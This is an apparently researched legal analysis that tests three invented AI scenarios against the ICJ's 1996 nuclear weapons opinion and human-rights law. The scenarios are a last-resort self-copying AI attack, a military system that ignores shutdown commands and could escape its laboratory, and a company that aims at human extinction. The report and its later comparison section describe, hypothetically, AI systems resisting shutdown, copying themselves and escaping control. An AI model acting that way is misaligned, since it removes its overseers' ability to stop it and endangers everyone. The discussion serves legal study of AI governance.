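No government has asked the Court about AI, so lawyers have to apply the nuclear rulings to invented cases to see what they imply for it, and few have tried. Lawyers and campaigners met in The Hague in July 2026 for the thirtieth anniversary of the 1996 opinion and discussed climate change, human rights and the Security Council veto. The programme on the website of PNND (2026), a network of legislators who oppose nuclear weapons, lists no session on AI. The Geneva Graduate Institute announced an anniversary webinar on AI in nuclear command systems, but that concerns the risk of nuclear war.

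Scholars of AI governance use the nuclear analogy, usually to propose new rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes writers who take nuclear agencies and arms control treaties as models for AI institutions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, cites the regimes on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as analogies for containing superintelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that existing law already obliges states to act, but they do not use the 1996 opinion. No jurist appears to have tested AI scenarios against that opinion and General Comment 36. The conclusions below are this report's own inferences from those texts and the 2025 climate opinion, and no court or scholar has endorsed them.

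### The facts of each scenario

Scenario A is a last-resort attack. A country of 40 million people is losing a war against an invader that has announced it will annex the whole territory. The government releases an AI system with orders to disable the invader's military command and supply networks. The system copies itself between computers and needs no further instructions. Engineers have warned the government in writing of a 5 per cent chance that nobody will be able to recall the system and that it will kill everyone on earth. The leaders hope this will not happen, but they release the system because they see no other way to save the state.

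Scenario B is a military project in peacetime. An army is secretly developing a system to plan and carry out cyber and drone attacks without human approval. In tests the system has twice failed to shut down on command, and the engineers cannot explain why or rule out that it could escape the laboratory. The state has neither used nor threatened force, and it continues the work.

In Scenario C, a private company is training an AI system. Its founders want the system to replace humanity, and in their written plan they expect nobody to be alive 50 years after the system's release. The government has read the plan. It gives the company no money or orders, but does nothing to stop the work. Independent experts disagree about whether the system could do what the founders want.

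All three states belong to the United Nations and have joined the Covenant, the Genocide Convention and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and some other military powers have not joined the Protocol. Nobody has died because of the systems in scenarios B and C.

### No specific ban covers any of them

In paragraph 57 of its opinion, the International Court of Justice observed that states had outlawed weapons of mass destruction through dedicated treaties. States have no such treaty on AI.

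Negotiations on autonomous weapons come closest. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons choose and attack targets after a person activates them, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit, when or where. States discussed them at a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks fall under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

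They agreed that experts would spend two years drafting an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol might cover the attack in scenario A and the army's system in scenario B, but not the company's project.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover the company. Under its main article, parties may not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means. Like the Red Cross, the draft cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. The draft binds no state, and a court would probably see it only as a sign that some people want to ban superintelligence.

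An advocate could instead look for a ban on the method of killing. If any of these systems engineered a disease as a weapon, the Biological Weapons Convention would apply, even though software had designed it. That argument is sound, but it would not help against a system that killed in other ways.

### Scenario A: the last-resort attack

Under the Charter, the invaded country has a right of self-defence and can argue that nothing less would save it. It can also cite paragraph 43, where the Court declined to quantify the risk of nuclear escalation and left states to bear it in mind.

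Opponents of the launch would start with the engineers' warning of a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people. That means 400 million expected deaths, ten times the country's population, and the invader wants to annex the country, not kill everyone in it. Most of the people at risk also live in states that have attacked nobody. The Court's reluctance to estimate risks helps the government less because its own staff have already given it an estimate. The launch is probably disproportionate and so unlawful under the Charter, although no rule specifies how much risk to others is allowed in self-defence.

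**Humanitarian law.** In paragraph 86, the Court held that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. The government could argue that software is not a weapon, but *The LLM Mirage* (2026) explains that this law covers means and methods of warfare based on their use and effects, so a weapon need not have a conventional physical form. An AI system ordered to attack an enemy's command network qualifies as a means or method of warfare.

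The government has a better argument about distinction. A nuclear explosion harms everyone nearby, but software can in principle attack a military network without harming a hospital's. If the system works as its engineers expect, it may spare more civilians than a bombing campaign would.

The difficulty is that it might not work. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is also indiscriminate if the attacker uses means whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. The protocol separately prohibits means of warfare that "may be expected" to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, even if the attacker does not intend the damage. A result with a 5 per cent probability may not count as "expected". Neutral countries could also revive the argument about fallout crossing their borders, which the Court left undecided.

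The survival exception remains, and a country facing annexation fits it well. But the Court based its doubt not only on the right to survival but also on the policy of deterrence and the conditions that nuclear powers had attached to their promises. Only the right to survival applies to AI, because no group of states has spent decades claiming a right to release a system it may be unable to recall.

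The law has also developed since 1996, when the Court declined to say whether the basic rules of humanitarian law are peremptory, or *jus cogens*. Škiljan (2026), in *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*, recalls that in 2001 the International Law Commission cited the Court's word "intransgressible" as a reason to treat these rules as peremptory. In 2022 the commission put them on its list of peremptory norms. If that is right, a state cannot set them aside to save itself. A defender of the launch could reply that the commission does not make law and did not say which rules are basic. But a list of basic rules that left out the protection of civilians would make little sense.

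The launch is therefore very probably unlawful under humanitarian law. Some doubt remains because the Court has never withdrawn its 1996 statement about extreme self-defence.

The leaders might still escape conviction for endangering humanity. Škiljan quotes the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians or the environment. These leaders knew only that their attack might cause such harm.

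**Genocide.** The leaders want to stop an army, so they lack the specific intent to destroy a group. They knowingly put every nation at risk, but accepting a risk is not the same as intending the result. The attack would be genocide only if they meant the system to wipe out the invader's people or another protected group.

**The right to life.** The launch very probably violates Article 6. For deaths caused by the fighting, humanitarian law determines whether there is a violation. Under paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the state should also have established that using the system was lawful before putting it into operation, which the engineers' warning makes very hard. The government's best reply is paragraph 67, where the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that an emergency threatening the nation's life may be relevant to whether a killing is arbitrary. That might excuse some deaths among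 the invader's civilians, but it is a weak justification for risking everyone else's lives.

**The duty to prevent harm.** Between the two enemies, this duty adds little, because the Court treated environmental damage in war as one factor in necessity and proportionality. Neutral states can rely on it more directly, since ordinary law generally continues to govern their relations with a country at war. The country at war would answer that no environmental duty can take away its right of self-defence, as the Court said in paragraph 30. But self-defence is a right against the attacker, so the neutral states probably have the better argument.

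### Scenario B: the system its makers cannot control

**The Charter.** Under paragraph 48, possessing a weapon is not automatically a threat, and this government has not announced any use. It could add that no general rule limits a state's armaments without its consent.

Opponents of the project can point out that the Court's reasoning assumes a weapon's owner decides whether to fire it. A system that ignores shutdown commands might attack without anyone intending it, so the government's peaceful intentions offer little reassurance. This is a good reason to worry about the project, but a threat normally requires a state to signal that it may use force. Secret development sends no such signal, so the project does not breach the Charter. If the system escaped and damaged another country, lawyers would disagree about whether an attack that no one had ordered was a use of force by the state.

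**Humanitarian law.** Most humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also applies in peacetime. It requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An honest review would probably conclude that the army could not lawfully use the system in its present state, because commanders cannot direct or limit what it does.

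The state can reply that Article 36 requires a review and does not prohibit development. It can treat the failed shutdowns as defects to repair, since armies test prototypes to find such defects. The state is right on this point. It breaks humanitarian law if it skips the review, but not just by continuing to build the system.

**Genocide.** The state has committed none of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention and does not intend to destroy a group. Opponents could argue only that it is reckless, and recklessness does not amount to genocidal intent.

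**The right to life.** Opponents can rely on paragraph 7 of General Comment 36, under which a state can violate the right to life even if no one has died. The threat here comes from the state's own laboratory, so opponents need not prove that the state failed to control a private company. The tests have also given the government a specific warning. Under paragraph 26, states should develop contingency plans, where necessary, for disasters that may affect the right to life, including "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services".

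The state would answer that paragraph 65 does not apply to a system that is still in a laboratory. That argument protects the decision to develop the system, but not careless testing. The state probably violates the right to life if it keeps running the system without containment that outside specialists would consider adequate.

The right to life would matter most if an escape harmed only the state's own population. In paragraph 50 the Court declined to address the use of nuclear weapons within a state's own borders, so the 1996 opinion gives those people almost no help. They could rely on the Covenant, but the Committee might reject a complaint filed before any accident, as it did with the two residents of Tahiti, because nobody could show that they were personally in danger.

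**The duty to prevent harm.** A closer nuclear parallel for this scenario is a weapons test. In paragraph 32, the Court recalled its 1995 order in New Zealand's case about French nuclear tests, which referred to states' obligations "to respect and protect the natural environment". A government that tests a dangerous AI system on its own territory is in a similar position to a state testing nuclear weapons.

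The duty would require due diligence, including containment, risk assessment and, where necessary, warnings to other states. Military secrecy does not fully excuse a failure to warn. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching ships.

The state's best defence is that the Court recognised a duty to protect the environment, not a duty to prevent every kind of harm. Burroughs offers a reply in his Hague conference talk, though he was discussing nuclear weapons. He suggests that when the Court called for nuclear disarmament in 1996, it was in effect applying the idea of preventing harm to civilian populations, infrastructure and civilization itself. His reading is a useful argument for an advocate but not an established rule, because the Court did not explain its conclusion that way and relied on a treaty that has no AI equivalent.

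The state would probably breach the existing duty if it had neither contained the system nor assessed the risk, and an escape threatened other countries' environment or their people's health. If the only danger was to banks or government records, the result would be uncertain. The duty would not prohibit the whole project in either case unless no available safeguard could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

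### Scenario C: the company that wants to replace humanity

The UN Charter's ban on force binds states. The company's conduct would count as the government's own if the government directed or controlled it, but in this scenario the government does neither.

Other countries have one promising argument. Under the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, a state must not acquiesce in organised activities on its territory directed towards terrorist acts in another state, if those acts involve force. A plan to kill everyone includes killing everyone abroad, and this government has read the plan and done nothing. It could reply that training a system is still far from an attack, and that the founders are not targeting any particular country. This argument is probably premature during training, but it would become much stronger if the company prepared to release the system.

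**Humanitarian law** does not apply because no armed conflict exists. Calling the system a weapon would not change that, although Article 36 would require a review if the army decided to acquire it.

**Genocide.** This scenario comes closest to genocide because the founders want people to disappear. The Genocide Convention covers private individuals as well as officials, and punishes conspiracy and attempt. In the Bosnian case the Court said that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A prosecutor could argue that a plan to kill everyone includes a plan to destroy every group, and that the government had known about it for months.

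That argument would probably fail because of the words "as such", as it would after a nuclear war that killed people everywhere. If so, the government would have no duty under the Convention to stop the company. The result would change if the plan called for one people to disappear first.

The government's strongest defence to a right-to-life claim is that the threat may be imaginary, since some experts doubt that the system will work. The government could also argue that believing machines should replace people is not a crime, and that due diligence does not require it to take on disproportionate burdens.

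The written plan largely answers the first point. If a group bought chemicals to poison a city's water, the police would step in even if chemists disagreed about whether the poison would work. The chemists' doubts would be a reason to investigate quickly.

The point about burdens is also weaker here than in most disputes over AI regulation. When a government restricts an ordinary developer, it has to weigh the medicines and services that the public might lose. Stopping this project would end a plan whose stated purpose is human extinction. If the company also sold useful products, the government could leave that part of the business alone, and the founders could still publish their beliefs.

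If the government does nothing, it very probably violates the right to life of its own residents and, on the Committee's reading, of people abroad. It must at least investigate, and must stop the training if the danger is credible. Paragraph 63 also bars states from aiding or assisting private activities that violate the right to life. Subsidising the project's data centre would count as assistance, though knowing about the project does not.

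**The duty to prevent harm.** Under the climate opinion, the government answers for its own failure to regulate the company. It cannot claim ignorance, and no harm could be more severe. It can argue, as in scenario B, that the duty protects the environment and that the danger is unproven. But the Court counted human health as part of the environment, and a plan that ends in everyone's death would harm human health, whatever the method. The government is probably breaching its duty by not acting, and other states could demand that it act before anyone is hurt, though the government might not consent to a lawsuit.

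The company would break few, if any, rules of international law, which mostly binds states. National criminal law would have to deal with the founders. Under paragraph 20 of General Comment 36, states must have effective criminal laws against violence that is likely to kill people.

### The results together

| Test | A: last-resort attack | B: uncontrollable military system | C: company project |
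|---|---|---|---|
| Specific ban | None | None | None |
| UN Charter | Probably unlawful, because the risk to everyone is disproportionate | No breach without a use or threat of force | Probably no breach during training |
| Humanitarian law | Very probably unlawful, though the survival exception leaves some doubt | The state must review the weapon, but may develop it | Does not apply |
| Genocide | No, unless the aim is to destroy a group | No | Probably not, because no group is singled out |
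| Right to life | Very probably violated | Probably violated if containment is inadequate | Very probably violated by the government's inaction |
| Duty to prevent harm | Neutral states can probably rely on it; it adds little between the enemies | Probably breached if the state does not contain or assess a risk to health or the environment | Probably breached by the government's inaction |
| Overall | The launch is very probably unlawful | Development is lawful, but careless development is not | The government must investigate, and stop a credible threat |

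"Probably" and "very probably" express legal judgment, not calculated odds. The answers on the duty to prevent harm are the least certain, because they depend on a court applying an environmental rule to AI.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons and civilization-ending AI are alike in the scale of harm they could cause, and the Court took that scale into account when it applied existing rules to nuclear weapons in 1996. In scenario A, scale determines whether the attack is proportionate, because without the 5 per cent chance of extinction it might be an ordinary and lawful cyber operation. In the other scenarios, the scale of the possible harm raises the standard of care.

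Nuclear weapons and AI could also both have uncontrollable effects, and AI may be worse in this respect. Fallout spreads with the wind, but it does not choose where to go and it weakens over time. In his commentary for RUSI, Des Browne calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent", because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. An escaped AI system might do all of these. However, every nuclear explosion releases heat, blast and radiation, whereas an AI system would have uncontrollable effects only if control failed. It is therefore easier to argue that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate by nature than that AI systems are.

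Both dangers also concern future generations, but in somewhat different ways. The Court was thinking of people who would be born with genetic defects or into a damaged environment, whereas if humanity ended, nobody would be born at all. Critics can object that people who never exist cannot be victims and that the law protects only those who will exist. Judge Shahabuddeen's argument avoids that problem because he relied on the UN Charter's assumption that there would be succeeding generations, not on rights belonging to the unborn. His reasoning fits extinction caused by AI at least as well as nuclear war, but it comes from a dissent.

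### Where the comparison fails

Most AI is not a weapon. Lawyers can apply humanitarian law in scenario A because a government orders an attack, but in scenario C it has nothing to regulate. AI would also be harder to ban than nuclear weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Inspectors can therefore look for enriched uranium, but no single ingredient separates a dangerous AI system from an office assistant. *From Slaves to Synths?* doubts that law can easily define, in computational terms, when a machine resembles a human mind.

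Advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to uranium. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow only its parties to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. But these chips also run ordinary services, and a developer may find ways to get more capability from fewer of them. Counting chips would help inspectors find large projects, but not determine their purpose.

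In 1996 the judges could address the owners of nuclear weapons directly, because governments control them. Companies develop most advanced AI, so judges would usually have to ask what a government should have done about someone else's conduct. This makes the founders in scenario C harder to hold to account than a general with a warhead, even though their purpose is worse. Private development does help advocates of regulation in one way, because a government can regulate a company without giving up a weapon on which its own defence depends.

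The harm from AI may also be unintended. The rules on genocide and threats, among others, depend on what somebody intends or signals, so an accident can kill everyone without breaking them. The right to life and the duty to prevent harm also cover negligence. They played almost no separate part in the Court's answer in 1996, but they are the most important rules in scenarios B and C.

The main difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI's worst effects are unproven. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that some scholars contrast the lack of international agreement about AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Precaution can justify acting before the evidence is complete, but a court would still not know what the complete evidence would show. Scenario A stipulates that the leaders have a written estimate of 5 per cent. In a real case, one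 group of engineers might say 5 per cent and another might say that no such risk existed, and the judges would have to decide whether to believe either.
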